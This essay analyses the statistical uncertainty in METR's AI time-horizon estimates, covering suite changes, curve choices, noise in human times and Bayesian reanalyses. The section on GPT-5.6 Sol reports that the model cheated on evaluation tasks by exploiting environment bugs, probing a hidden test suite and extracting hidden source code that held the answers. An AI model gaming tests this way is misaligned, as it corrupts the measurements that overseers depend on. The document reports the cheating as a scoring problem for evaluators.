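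A simpler check would be to fit the trend to the 89 surviving longer tasks alone and then to the 73 new ones alone. Neither check would distinguish a change in a task's definition from a change in its human time unless the analyst kept both versions of each updated task. METR has published the data for both suites, so outsiders could do this. In its release, METR used paired tests to compare the two platforms but not the two suites.

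Shared tasks also matter when readers compare models on one suite. The forum post complained that METR's intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet is obviously better. A METR staff member replied that the differences between models are generally significant and that METR probably needs a better way to present the uncertainty.

TH1.1 is more a revision of TH1's measurement than independent evidence that progress has sped up, because it uses many of the same models and tasks. TH1 already gave a doubling time of 109 days for models since 2024, and TH1.1 gives 89 days. Some readers did take the update as independent evidence. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* argues that it confirms a doubling time of about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year, where the earlier evidence for faster growth had rested on only six data points.

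The post acknowledges that the result could be an artefact of the tasks METR chose, so it cites the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. The index also began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024. Because it uses other tasks, it provides evidence about the acceleration that a second version of METR's suite can't.

### When the pool of tasks changes

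METR thinks that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and therefore reflect a slightly different underlying trend. It calls this a natural consequence of updating the tasks without rigid selection criteria. It considers TH1.1 an improvement overall, even though the new suite slightly changes what METR is estimating.

The TH1 interval describes how much the estimate would vary across task suites drawn from the same pool as TH1. If METR's later additions come from a different pool, there is no reason to expect that interval to contain the TH1.1 result 95% of the time. Each interval could be correct for its own pool, but neither would account for the change in the estimate caused by switching pools.

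In Nguyen and Fithian's framework, a model's true horizon depends on its average success rate at each task length. Adding long tasks therefore makes the estimated success rate at those lengths more precise without changing the true horizon. The true horizon changes only if tasks of the same length become easier or harder. For example, if the new HCAST tasks of about 10 minutes are harder for AI models than the old ones, GPT-4's true horizon on the new pool is shorter.

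A model's estimated horizon can change even when its true horizon doesn't, because the logistic curve only approximates how success varies with task length. The curve has the same slope at all task lengths, including the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, and where it crosses that stretch depends on how many tasks are on either side. Adding tasks of several hours can therefore shift the fitted horizon of a model that fails nearly all of them. The fall in GPT-4's horizon could come from this effect, from harder short tasks, or from both, and METR's published estimates alone are not enough to tell which.

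Changing the suite shortened the estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 by 35 days. On TH1, the 95% interval extends 36 days below the estimate, so one ordinary update to the suite moved the trend by about as much as METR's interval allows for an entirely new draw of tasks. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes without any change in the model, a bigger jump than the one from o3 to GPT-5 on TH1. Anyone comparing a model's horizon with an older figure should therefore check that both come from the same suite.

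## February to October 2026: uncertainty that resampling leaves out

METR's bootstrap fits the same formula to the same human times in every resample. Three reanalyses in 2026 changed those fixed parts. In February, Jonas Moss replaced METR's whole procedure with a Bayesian model in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*. In March, METR published a note in which Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with it, tried different curves and corrected for errors in the human times. In October, Nguyen and Fithian let the relationship between human time and difficulty bend.

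### A penalty in METR's own code

METR's method is supposed to find the horizon h and slope β that make a model's results most probable. Until 3 March 2026, the code maximised something slightly different:

C × (log-likelihood) − β²

METR had set the regularisation parameter C to 10. Statisticians often use regularisation to prevent overfitting, but here it pulled β towards zero and made every fitted curve a little too flat.

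By flattening the fitted curves, the penalty lengthened the estimated horizons of strong models and shortened those of weak ones. Suppose a strong model's results fix its success rate at 75% on two-hour tasks. Its horizon is 2 × 3^(1/β) hours, which is 10.8 hours with a slope of β = 0.65 and 12.5 hours with β = 0.60. If a weak model's results fix its success rate at 25% on ten-minute tasks, the same change in slope shortens its horizon from 1.8 minutes to 1.6.

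Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. METR left the penalty in the code for convenience but made it negligible by raising C to 100,000. The bootstrap did not reveal the problem because all 10,000 resamples applied the same penalty.

### Failures on very easy tasks

Models sometimes fail tasks far shorter than their time horizons. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on these tasks, so a few failures can flatten the whole fitted curve.

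For a model with a 12-hour horizon, a slope of 1 gives a 99.3% chance of success on a five-minute task, and a slope of 0.6 gives 95.2%. A failure lowers the log-likelihood by 5.0 with the steep curve and by 3.0 with the flat one, while a success barely lowers it with either. If the model fails more than about 2% of its five-minute tasks, the flat curve fits those tasks better. The flat curve then crosses 50% at a longer task length if the model's horizon is near the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

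Barry tested this on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon of any model METR had measured by 20 March. He changed its data to show it succeeding at every task under 15 minutes. The altered results are strictly better than the real ones, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. No other model's 50% horizon dropped substantially, probably because Opus 4.6 is the closest to the upper end of the task suite.

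He then fitted a range of alternatives to the standard curve.

| Approach | What changes |
|---|---|
| Common slope | All models share one value of β |
| Reliability ceiling | The predicted success rate is the logistic one times 0.995, so no task is ever certain |
| Cauchy curve | The curve approaches 0% and 100% much more slowly |
| Weibull curve | Failure works like death in a survival study, with task length in place of time |
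| Least squares | The fit minimises squared errors in success rates, which weakens the influence of predictions near 0% and 100% |
| Local methods | Rolling averages, locally fitted lines and monotone curves replace the fixed formula |

For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varies by a factor of about 1.5 across these methods, and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. Most alternatives lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Barry cautions that he spent little time on each method and may have configured some badly.

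Evidence from mathematics also suggests that the choice of curve rarely changes the broad results. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems and compared it with a curve in which success decays exponentially with human time. The two ranked models similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. This agreement is weak, though, since horizons that differ by 35% would usually still be of the same order of magnitude.

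### Why a common slope predicts better

To compare the curves, Barry tested how well each one predicts results that it was not fitted to. For each model and each task family, he:

1. removed all of the model's runs on that family
2. fitted the curve to the rest
3. predicted the model's success rate on each task in the missing family
4. scored the predictions by squared error and by log-likelihood

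He repeated this for every family and averaged the scores, using the same family weights as METR's main fit. He left out whole families because results on one task help predict results on similar tasks.

The common slope had the best score on both measures. Barry first pulled each model's slope towards the average rather than towards zero, and the predictions kept improving as he pulled harder, until all the slopes were equal. Models may well have somewhat different slopes, but METR has too few tasks to estimate the differences, so separate slopes add more noise than information. Several other methods, including the original logistic curve and the Weibull curve, performed about equally well.

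Barry's figures imply a 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 of about 8 hours 20 minutes with the common slope (about 0.84), compared with 11 hours 59 minutes with the model's own slope (about 0.59). The test rewards good predictions across all tasks and models, so it does not directly show that the shorter horizon is closer to the truth for this model. But it is a good reason to distrust a horizon that depends on an unusually flat slope.

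A common slope also links the models' estimates, which METR otherwise fits separately. Adding a new model can change the estimates for older ones. An error in the slope affects every model, most of all those whose horizons are near the lengths of the suite's shortest or longest tasks.

### Removing the public tasks

About 15% of the tasks in TH1.1 are public: 1 of the 66 SWAA tasks, 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks and all 5 RE-Bench tasks. A developer could train on these, deliberately or not, although the public listings ask people not to. Barry therefore recalculated every horizon using only the private tasks.

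Most 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, some up and some down. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Comparing Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 on the public tasks that Opus 4.5 didn't always pass shows where most of the difference comes from.

| Public task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Training a chat model by reinforcement learning (RE-Bench) | 0% | 100% |
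| Solving programming-contest problems in Rust (RE-Bench) | 25% | 100% |
| Small scaling-law experiment (RE-Bench) | 25% | 86% |
| Repairing a model's embeddings (RE-Bench) | 50% | 100% |
| Symbolic regression, level 2 (HCAST) | 0% | 83% |
| Research question, "which does worse" (HCAST) | 0% | 0% |

When METR asked, Anthropic said that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Simple checks also found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench tasks. RE-Bench consists mostly of optimisation problems, and Opus 4.6 is unusually good at other problems of that kind too. Barry suspects that the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can matter.

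The bootstrap covers some of this, because resamples include the RE-Bench tasks different numbers of times. But each of those five tasks is its own family, and with 79 families only about 0.6% of resamples would leave out all five. If a developer had trained on the public tasks, this contamination would inflate the model's scores in nearly every resample, and the interval would be centred too high.

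### Errors in the human times

Every resample reuses the same human times, which are very noisy. Barry estimates that 80% of single baselines are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length. He assessed researchers' estimates using tasks that METR had estimated before they were baselined, and about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of 4.

He models the errors as normal on a logarithmic scale. The standard deviation is 0.78/√n for a task with n successful baselines and 1.05 for a task with only an estimate. The 95% range extends by a factor of about 4.6 in each direction for a task with one baseline, 2.9 for two, and 7.8 for an estimate. A task that a researcher estimated at 8 hours could plausibly take from one hour to more than 60.

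These errors don't simply average out, because the longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates than underestimates, just as the top scorers on a noisy test are more likely to have been lucky. Suppose the true lengths of the tasks from 1 minute to 30 hours follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on 42 minutes with a standard deviation of 2.2. A task with an estimate of 24 hours would then typically take about 12. Models that succeed at such tasks therefore seem able to handle longer work than they can.

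Noise in the recorded task lengths also flattens the fitted curve, because it mixes easier and harder tasks at each length. This lowers 80% horizons for nearly all models and raises 50% horizons for models with horizons near the length of the suite's longest tasks.

As a simple correction, Barry first treated every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task. This lowered recent 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. Some remained above 8 hours, so a few wildly overestimated tasks can't be the only reason for these long horizons. The cap doesn't correct a task that takes 2 hours but is recorded as taking 6.

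### Adding noise in order to remove it

His second correction uses simulation and extrapolation, or SIMEX. Nobody can remove the noise from the human times, but anyone can add more of it and see what happens. The procedure is:

1. Choose a multiple λ of the noise that is already in the data.
2. Create 200 copies of the task suite. In each copy, multiply every human time by a random factor whose variance on the logarithmic scale is λ times the estimated variance for that task. Leave the SWAA tasks alone, since METR timed them differently and they hardly affect the result.
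3. Fit the time horizon to each copy.
4. Repeat for several values of λ, and fit the curve e^(cλ) to the ratio of the new horizons to the original one.
5. Extend the curve back to λ = −1, where the total noise would be zero. The corrected horizon is the original one times e^(−c).

For Opus 4.6, SIMEX lowers the 50% horizon by 36%, which means that doubling the noise variance raises it by about 56% on average. Across individual copies, the 95% range for that increase runs from 0% to 150%. Running the same calculation backwards from those two extremes would give a reduction of between 0% and 60%, the same range that Barry says he can't rule out.

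The next table shows his corrected 50% horizons for Opus 4.6 with four of the curves. The uncorrected figures for the last three follow from the percentage changes he reports.

| Curve | All tasks, uncorrected | All tasks, corrected | Private tasks only, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope | 11 h 59 min | 7 h 38 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Logistic, reliability ceiling | about 11 h | 7 h 4 min | 5 h 9 min |
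| Weibull | about 11 h | 6 h 49 min | 5 h 13 min |
| Logistic, common slope | about 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min | 5 h 36 min |

The corrected figures are much closer together than the uncorrected ones. The common-slope figure hardly changes when Barry corrects for noise, presumably because using a common slope had already removed most of the distortion from an overly flat curve. So the reductions from a better curve and from less noise largely overlap, and adding them would count much of the same reduction twice. The choice between all tasks and private tasks still matters after the correction.

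Across the methods and both sets of tasks, Barry concludes that noise could account for 25% to 40% of Opus 4.6's 50% horizon under the current logistic model. The correction has little effect on 50% horizons for models before Opus 4.5. He is very uncertain about the size of this effect and warns against relying heavily on the numbers. SIMEX extrapolates beyond the data by design, and it depends on his estimate of how noisy the times are. The locally fitted line never crossed 50% for some noisy copies of the data, so that method produced no estimate.

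SIMEX also assumes that the errors are centred on the true length, which may be wrong for long tasks because METR discards failed baselines. Kwa and colleagues report that the success rate of baselines on longer tasks is often below 50%. Failures are so common that METR's method gives its human baseliners a horizon of only about 1.5 hours, although METR paid them for up to 8 hours per task. Kwa and colleagues think the pay scheme made that figure artificially low. Keeping only the successful baselines makes long tasks look too short, so METR may be underestimating the pace of improvement. Selecting the highest recorded times, however, makes long tasks look too long. It is unclear which effect is larger.

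### Why Barry still puts the choice of tasks first

Barry considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty, ahead of any choice of curve or correction. With only about 230 tasks, the kinds of task that happen to be common at a given length strongly influence the result. The published intervals already include this uncertainty, but not the other errors. He finds that reasonable changes to the method generally leave the estimates within those intervals.

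A rough calculation supports the ranking. If the errors in the method were independent of the choice of tasks and had a 95% range of a factor of 1.5 each way, adding them to an interval of a factor of 2 would widen it only to about 2.2, because independent errors combine on a log scale as the square root of the sum of their squares.

But that treats the omitted errors as equally likely to go in either direction, and for recent models most corrections lower the estimate. An interval of the right width could still be centred too high. For Opus 4.6, every corrected estimate in the table is at least a third below the headline figure. Dropping the SWAA tasks, by contrast, moves horizons by less than 10%.

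### A Bayesian model with a difficulty for every task

Moss's model goes back to item response theory, from which METR borrowed its method. The log-odds that a model succeeds at a task are

a(θ − b)

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. METR equates difficulty with the logarithm of human time, whereas Moss assumes only that the two rise together on average and adds a random term for each task. These terms are large enough that a task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length is as hard for a model as a typical task 4.7 times longer. An unusually hard 10-minute task may therefore be as hard as a typical 47-minute one.

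The model estimates all the difficulties and abilities together with the trend. Each AI model's ability equals a smooth function of its release date plus a random deviation, because models released at the same time can differ in ability. If ability rises in a straight line, the doubling time is the rise in ability needed to double the horizon, divided by the rise in ability per month. Moss gets 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1.

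Moss fitted the TH1.1 data with a straight line, a quadratic curve that accelerates, a power law that can speed up or slow down, and an S-shaped curve that levels off. All four fit about equally well. Their scores for predicting held-out data differ by at most about 6 points, which Moss treats as too little to choose between them, but their forecasts are quite different.

| Trend in ability | One-month horizon: average date (95% interval) | 125-year horizon: average date (95% interval) |
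|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

(Moss uses 125 years because the AI Futures forecasting group uses it as a threshold for an AI that can automate coding.)

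Each interval assumes that its trend shape is correct. The intervals for the one-month horizon are between 14 and 20 months wide, and none of them allows for growth levelling off. A single interval would require a weight for each shape, and the data do very little to determine those weights. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date, and the data barely changed the model's prior probabilities for that date.

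### METR's replies

On its results page, METR defends the exponential with the curve comparison from its 2025 paper and adds that it has seen no sign of growth slowing. Thomas Kwa replied to Moss that, over METR's full data going back to GPT-2, he expected only the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law to fit well. Moss refitted all four shapes to the combined data from both suites, and they still differed by at most about 3 points, though the older models added a visible kink that a single smooth trend fits poorly.

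Korenblit, a data science undergraduate, extended Moss's model in a forum comment by fitting a trend with a bend in it. The bend fits best in early 2024, after which ability rises more than seven times as fast as before. When combining this model with a straight-line trend, Korenblit gives it 64% of the weight, but calls the preference a lean because the two fit almost equally well. The comment has not been peer reviewed.

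The other disagreement was about 80% horizons. Moss argued that METR's were about ten times too long, because they describe a task of typical difficulty for its length. A random task of the same length may be much harder, and hard tasks lower the average success rate by more than easy ones raise it. Kwa replied that METR's curve is fitted to all the tasks of each length, so it is closer to describing a random task. Barry agreed, and Moss accepted that the original description of METR's method was wrong.

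For one recent model, probably Opus 4.5, Moss estimated an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes for a typical task and 5 minutes for a random one, while METR estimated 42 minutes. A rough check suggests that 5 minutes is too low. If every task has the same slope, a 50% horizon of 320 minutes, a typical 80% horizon of 110 minutes and the spread in difficulty that Moss reports give an 80% horizon of about an hour for a random task. Moss's model lets slopes differ between tasks, which may explain part of the difference between 5 minutes and an hour.

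Barry suggested another cause. Moss used the same amount of random variation for every task, whether its human time came from baselines or a researcher's guess, so errors in the guesses are treated as real variation in difficulty. Barry's Bayesian model keeps the two kinds of task separate and gives 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models.

### Comparing a bootstrap interval with a Bayesian one

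METR estimates a doubling time since 2023 of 131 days (4.3 months) from the same suite and a similar set of models, with a bootstrap interval of 107 to 161 days (3.5 to 5.3 months). Moss's estimate is the same, but its interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months is about a fifth narrower when measured in doublings per year.

The intervals differ in meaning and in what they allow for. METR's shows how much the estimate would vary if the suite were redrawn. Moss's has a 95% probability of containing the doubling time, assuming that the model and its priors (starting probabilities) are right.

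| Source of uncertainty | METR's bootstrap | Moss's Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Resamples tasks | Random difficulty for each task |
| Similar tasks in the same family | Resamples families | None described |
| Which models labs released | Fixed | Random deviation from the trend |
| Human times | Fixed | Fixed |
| Shape of the trend | Fixed | Fixed within each of four fits |

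So the close match between the two intervals is partly a coincidence. Moss includes the scatter of models around the trend, which METR leaves out, while METR's resampling counts some of the variation between tasks twice. The match is also no evidence that the human times are accurate, since both methods treat the same recorded times as exact. Moss writes that all the intervals in the analysis are too narrow for this reason and that the effect could be large. Moss did not have all the raw data from the baselines.

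A Bayesian model can handle uncertain human times more naturally than the bootstrap can, by treating each task's true length as another unknown. It estimates these lengths jointly with the other unknowns, so AI models' results on a task can influence the estimate of its length. Korenblit added this layer, using the individual baseline times that METR has published. The errors had heavier tails than the bell curve assumed in Barry's SIMEX correction, so very large errors are more common than the correction allows for. Increasing the assumed error in researchers' guesses from 0.8 to 1.25 on the logarithmic scale changed the results very little.

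A Bayesian interval depends on the priors. Moss let AI coding tools choose them and did not test how much they matter, reasoning that there is a lot of data. This is reasonable for a doubling time within the period that the data cover, but much less so for forecasts, where Moss says that the prior choice of trend shape dominates.

### A curve that bends between 2 and 30 minutes

Barry had tried splines, but he fitted a separate one to each model, and they did not beat the simpler curves. Nguyen and Fithian share a single spline among all 26 models. Their first model sets the log-odds of success to

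α − βf(log₂ t)

where α is the ability of the AI model, and f is a smooth curve that can only rise as human time t increases. It replaces the straight line in METR's formula, and all the models' results help to determine its shape. Their second model adds random difficulties for families and for individual tasks, as Moss does for tasks, and allows for agreement between runs.

In both models, f is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, which makes GPT-4's horizon very sensitive to errors in estimated ability. If difficulty rises only a fifth as fast there as elsewhere, an error that would otherwise change a horizon by 20% changes it by a factor of 1.2⁵, or about 2.5.

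Nguyen and Fithian tested their statistical models by splitting the 79 task families into five groups and predicting the results in each group from the other four. They used four scores, each with three ways of weighting tasks and families. One score tests the 50% horizon directly by adding half a point each time an AI model fails a task shorter than its horizon or succeeds at a longer one.

Both of their models did better than the logistic curve with a common slope on all 12 measures, and the common slope beat METR's separate slopes on 11. The improvement is clearest when results are pooled across all the AI models. For most individual AI models, it is too small to distinguish from chance. Much of the gain comes from the GPT-4-era models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the new estimates for some of these fall outside METR's 95% intervals. Those intervals are probably too narrow, because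 METR's method forces a straight line through the flat stretch in every resample.

For the strongest models, all three curves nearly coincide. The spline therefore supports METR's logistic formula in the range that matters for recent models. It doesn't address Barry's concerns about the longest tasks, where errors in human times are largest, because Nguyen and Fithian take the human times as given.

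They also compared METR's horizons with the abilities that their second model estimates, which do not depend on converting difficulty back into time. After rescaling, these abilities match METR's horizons with an R² of 0.996, more closely than the researchers' own horizons do. The researchers suggest that METR's chart may really show general ability on the suite. The steady growth would then be real, but a doubling on the chart would not always mean that a model can do tasks twice as long.

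### Errors that tilt the trend

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. In its January note, METR estimates that different conventions for human times could change horizons by more than 25%. For example, using the ordinary average of baseline times instead of the geometric mean would raise the averages by about 25%, and using top engineers as baseliners would lower them. If every horizon were 25% longer, a forecast based on a 4.3-month doubling time would move by only about six weeks. In practice the change would not be uniform, because tasks with one baseline or none would keep their current times, and most of the longest tasks have none.

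The errors in this table do not all have the same effect.

| Omitted error | Horizons that change | Effect on the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Training on public tasks | One model's, upwards | Raises a single point |
| Failures on very easy tasks | Mainly those near the end of the suite, upwards | Too steep at the recent end |
| Choice of baseliners or type of average | All, by a similar factor | Little change in the doubling time |
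| Penalty on steep slopes, until March 2026 | Strong models' upwards, weak models' downwards | Too steep |
| Random errors in human times | Strongest models', upwards | Too steep at the recent end |
| Ignoring failed baselines | Strongest models', downwards | Too flat at the recent end |
| Straight line from 2 to 30 minutes | Those between about 2 and 15 minutes | Bends the trend in the GPT-4 era |

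The effect of a tilt on the doubling time depends on the length of the period, as it did for the errors in METR's 2025 sensitivity analysis. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes to 11 hours 59 minutes. That is about 7.7 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.6 months. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 is 36% lower, as the SIMEX correction suggests, and GPT-4's is unchanged, the doubling time becomes 5.0 months. The increase of 0.4 months is about half the distance from Moss's estimate to the upper end of his interval.

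From o3 to Opus 4.6, about ten months, the same correction has a much larger effect, lengthening the doubling time from 3.9 months to 5.2. (The GPT-4 and o3 horizons here are METR's January figures, from before it removed the penalty.) A two-point comparison is cruder than METR's fitted trend. But the correction hardly affects models before Opus 4.5, so nearly all of it falls on the last few points of the chart, which people use to judge whether progress is speeding up.

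## February to June 2026: estimates beyond the longest tasks

METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its results page on 20 February 2026. On 3 March, it removed the penalty on steep slopes and corrected the estimate to 12 hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the technology journalist Lee (2026) reports METR's 95% interval as 5 to 66 hours. If horizons double every 4.3 months, that interval extends from about 5 months of progress behind the estimate to almost 11 months ahead of it.

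Lee points out that the estimate is twice that of GPT-5.2, the previous leader, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. He concludes that nobody can tell whether this apparent sharp acceleration is real or a statistical artefact. David Rein of METR wrote on Twitter that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it".

*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster's post from March 2026, revises predictions made a month earlier. The earlier median forecast for the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The post does not take the 12-hour estimate literally. METR's 95% interval for a model that already existed spans a factor of 13, wider than the factor of about 10 that the forecast spans when widened to a 95% interval.

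An April 2026 forum post calling for a bigger benchmark attributed the wide interval for Opus 4.6 to the distribution of task lengths. The model passed 94% of runs on tasks between 16 minutes and 1.1 hours, so tasks shorter than that give almost no information about where its success rate falls to 50%. The post also argued that METR's chart hid how lopsided the interval was by cutting off the top of the error bar. A METR staff member agreed that the horizon of Opus 4.6 was beyond what TH1.1 could accurately measure. Another commenter noted that part of the width comes from the convention of reporting 95% intervals. A 68% interval would run from roughly 8 hours to under 30 hours.

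### Where the upper limit comes from

An example shows why these intervals stretch upwards. Suppose a suite has so many half-hour tasks that a model's success rate on them is effectively fixed at 95%. It also has six 16-hour tasks, each from its own family, and the model always passes three and always fails the other three. A logistic curve has two free parameters, so it can fit both success rates exactly, and the 50% horizon is 16 hours. Each resample draws six long tasks with replacement.

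| Passes among the six long tasks | Share of resamples | Fitted horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | about 30 minutes |
| 1 | 9.4% | 4.7 hours |
| 2 | 23.4% | 8.3 hours |
| 3 | 31.3% | 16 hours |
| 4 | 23.4% | 47 hours |
| 5 | 9.4% | 1,044 hours |
| 6 | 1.6% | none, because the curve never falls to 50% |

One fewer pass would halve the estimated horizon, and one more would nearly triple it. The 95% interval runs from 4.7 to 1,044 hours, although no task in this suite is longer than 16 hours. The upper limit comes from a logistic curve that is nearly flat at 16 hours and is extrapolated to 65 times that length.

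METR's real intervals are less extreme than this because the suite has 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, and tasks of intermediate length also constrain the curve. But the same thing happens when a model's failures on long tasks come from only a few families. With 79 families, the chance that a resample omits a particular set of m families is (1 − m/79)^79, which is 4.7% for three families and 1.6% for four. The upper limit of a 95% interval depends on the highest 2.5% of resamples, so if all the evidence that a model fails long tasks comes from three families or fewer, the upper limit comes from resamples that contain none of it.

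The longest HCAST tasks take a person about 30 hours, less than half the 66-hour upper limit of the interval for Opus 4.6. The lower limit of 5 hours is much more trustworthy because METR has dozens of tasks on either side of it. It is still affected by errors in the human times and by the sensitivity to the choice of curve that Barry found for this model.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the 16-hour limit

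On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current suite. Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks are at least 16 hours long. METR gave the model's horizon as at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

Five tasks alone establish very little about a model's success rate. If each task is scored pass or fail, the 95% interval around a 50% success rate runs from about 6% to 94%. Even a perfect score would be weak evidence, since a model with a true success rate of 55% would pass all five about one time in 20.

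METR uses "at least 16 hours" to avoid giving a more exact number above that point, because its warning is about how far the suite can measure. The figure is not a lower bound on the horizon. The interval starts at 8.5 hours, so the data are compatible with a horizon of about half the headline figure.

The April forum post predicted, before METR published the result, that Mythos's time horizon would be significantly longer than Opus 4.5's but not significantly longer than Opus 4.6's. Both predictions hold up reasonably well. The estimate for Mythos is only a third higher than the estimate for Opus 4.6, and the two intervals mostly overlap. It is three times the January estimate for Opus 4.5, a significant difference if the two models' errors have a correlation of about 0.14 or more.

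The interval for Mythos is also narrower than the one for Opus 4.6, despite the longer horizon, probably because the Mythos curve is steeper. A steeper curve reduces the uncertainty in the 50% horizon. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam's November 2026 critique of extrapolating METR's chart, gives Mythos an 80% horizon of 4 hours. Together with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, that implies a slope of about 1, compared with 0.59 for Opus 4.6.

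Some readers took the notice to mean that Mythos had broken the chart. The cognitive scientist and AI critic Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the suite lacked long enough tasks only at the 50% level, which he considers arbitrary, and that it still had plenty of room at 80% and more at 95%. He is right about 80%, because Mythos's 4-hour horizon at that level is well within the range the tasks cover. The 95% level is harder to use. With a slope of 1, Mythos's 95% horizon would be about 50 minutes. METR has many tasks around that length, but a few faulty ones could lower the estimate a lot, which is the same problem Kwa raised for 99% horizons.

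### GPT-5.6 Sol: three ways to score the same runs

In June, METR (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on TH1.1 and obtained estimates that differed by a factor of more than 20, depending on how it scored cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case the model included an exploit in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with ReAct, its simple agent scaffold.

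| Model and scoring | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Upper limit ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating runs discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 161 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counts as success | over 270 hours | not given | |

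METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. The upper limit of the second GPT-5.6 Sol estimate is 11,400 hours, almost six years of full-time work. It is so high because METR discarded the cheating runs and so had no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, as happens in the toy example when the failures drop out.

A bootstrap doesn't capture uncertainty about the scoring rule, because the analyst chooses the rule before resampling and every resample follows it. The interval from 5 to 40 hours contains neither of the other two estimates. When METR applied the same rule to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, relabelling 14 runs cut the estimate by 28%, which left it well inside that model's interval. For a model that cheats often on the longest tasks, the choice of rule changes the estimate more than the sampling variation that the bootstrap measures.

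The three rules make different assumptions about how the model would have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure assumes that it could not have solved any of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives the same horizon as assuming that it would have solved all of them. Apart from sampling error and undetected cheating, its honest performance must lie between those two, so the range from 11.3 to over 270 hours is a worst-case bound. Discarding the runs assumes that the model was equally likely to cheat whether or not it could do the task. If it cheats mostly when it is stuck, discarding them mostly removes runs that would have failed, and the resulting estimate of 71 hours is too high.

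METR believes that the prompts in its scaffold and the exact wording of task instructions can also influence the rate of cheating. It flags suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review them, but detection is still imperfect. Undetected cheating counts as a success, and a legitimate run mistaken for cheating counts as a failure.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, but it based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a sensible way to judge one model, but the conclusion can't also serve as evidence that the trend continued, because it was partly based on that trend.

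### How a lower bound enters a trend

An analyst fitting a trend line must decide how to handle the estimate of "at least 16 hours" for Mythos. The simplest options are to leave the model out or to treat its horizon as exactly 16 hours. A third is to treat the horizon as censored, meaning it is known only to be at least 16 hours. Medical researchers do this with the survival times of patients who are still alive when a study ends.

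In a censored fit, the line is a + bx, where x is the release date and the horizon is on a base-2 logarithmic scale. A model with an exact estimate contributes the usual squared distance from the line. A model with a lower bound c instead contributes

ln Φ((a + bx − c)/σ)

to the log-likelihood, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the typical error of one model's log horizon. This term is close to zero when the line passes well above the bound, so the fit does not penalise a line for being too high there. It falls quickly as the line drops below the bound.

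A small example uses four models: o3 (April 2025, 121 minutes), GPT-5 (August 2025, 214 minutes), Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025, 320 minutes) and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026, 12 hours). The first three figures come from METR's January release, before METR removed the penalty on steep slopes. Using these older figures affects all the treatments of Mythos equally. The example includes Mythos as an April 2026 model and uses a σ of 0.5 doublings.

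| Treatment of Mythos Preview | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Left out | 4.0 months |
| Exactly 16 hours | 3.9 months |
| Censored at 16 hours | 3.5 months |
| At its lower limit, 8.5 hours | 5.0 months |
| At its upper limit, 55 hours | 2.8 months |

The first two rows nearly agree because the line through the other four models predicts about 15 hours for April 2026. Censoring gives a faster trend because it allows for a horizon well above 16 hours and rules out very little. But it overstates what METR found, because it treats the horizon as certainly above 16 hours, and the interval for Mythos extends down to 8.5 hours. The last two rows better show how uncertain the trend is because of this one model, even with the other four horizons held fixed.

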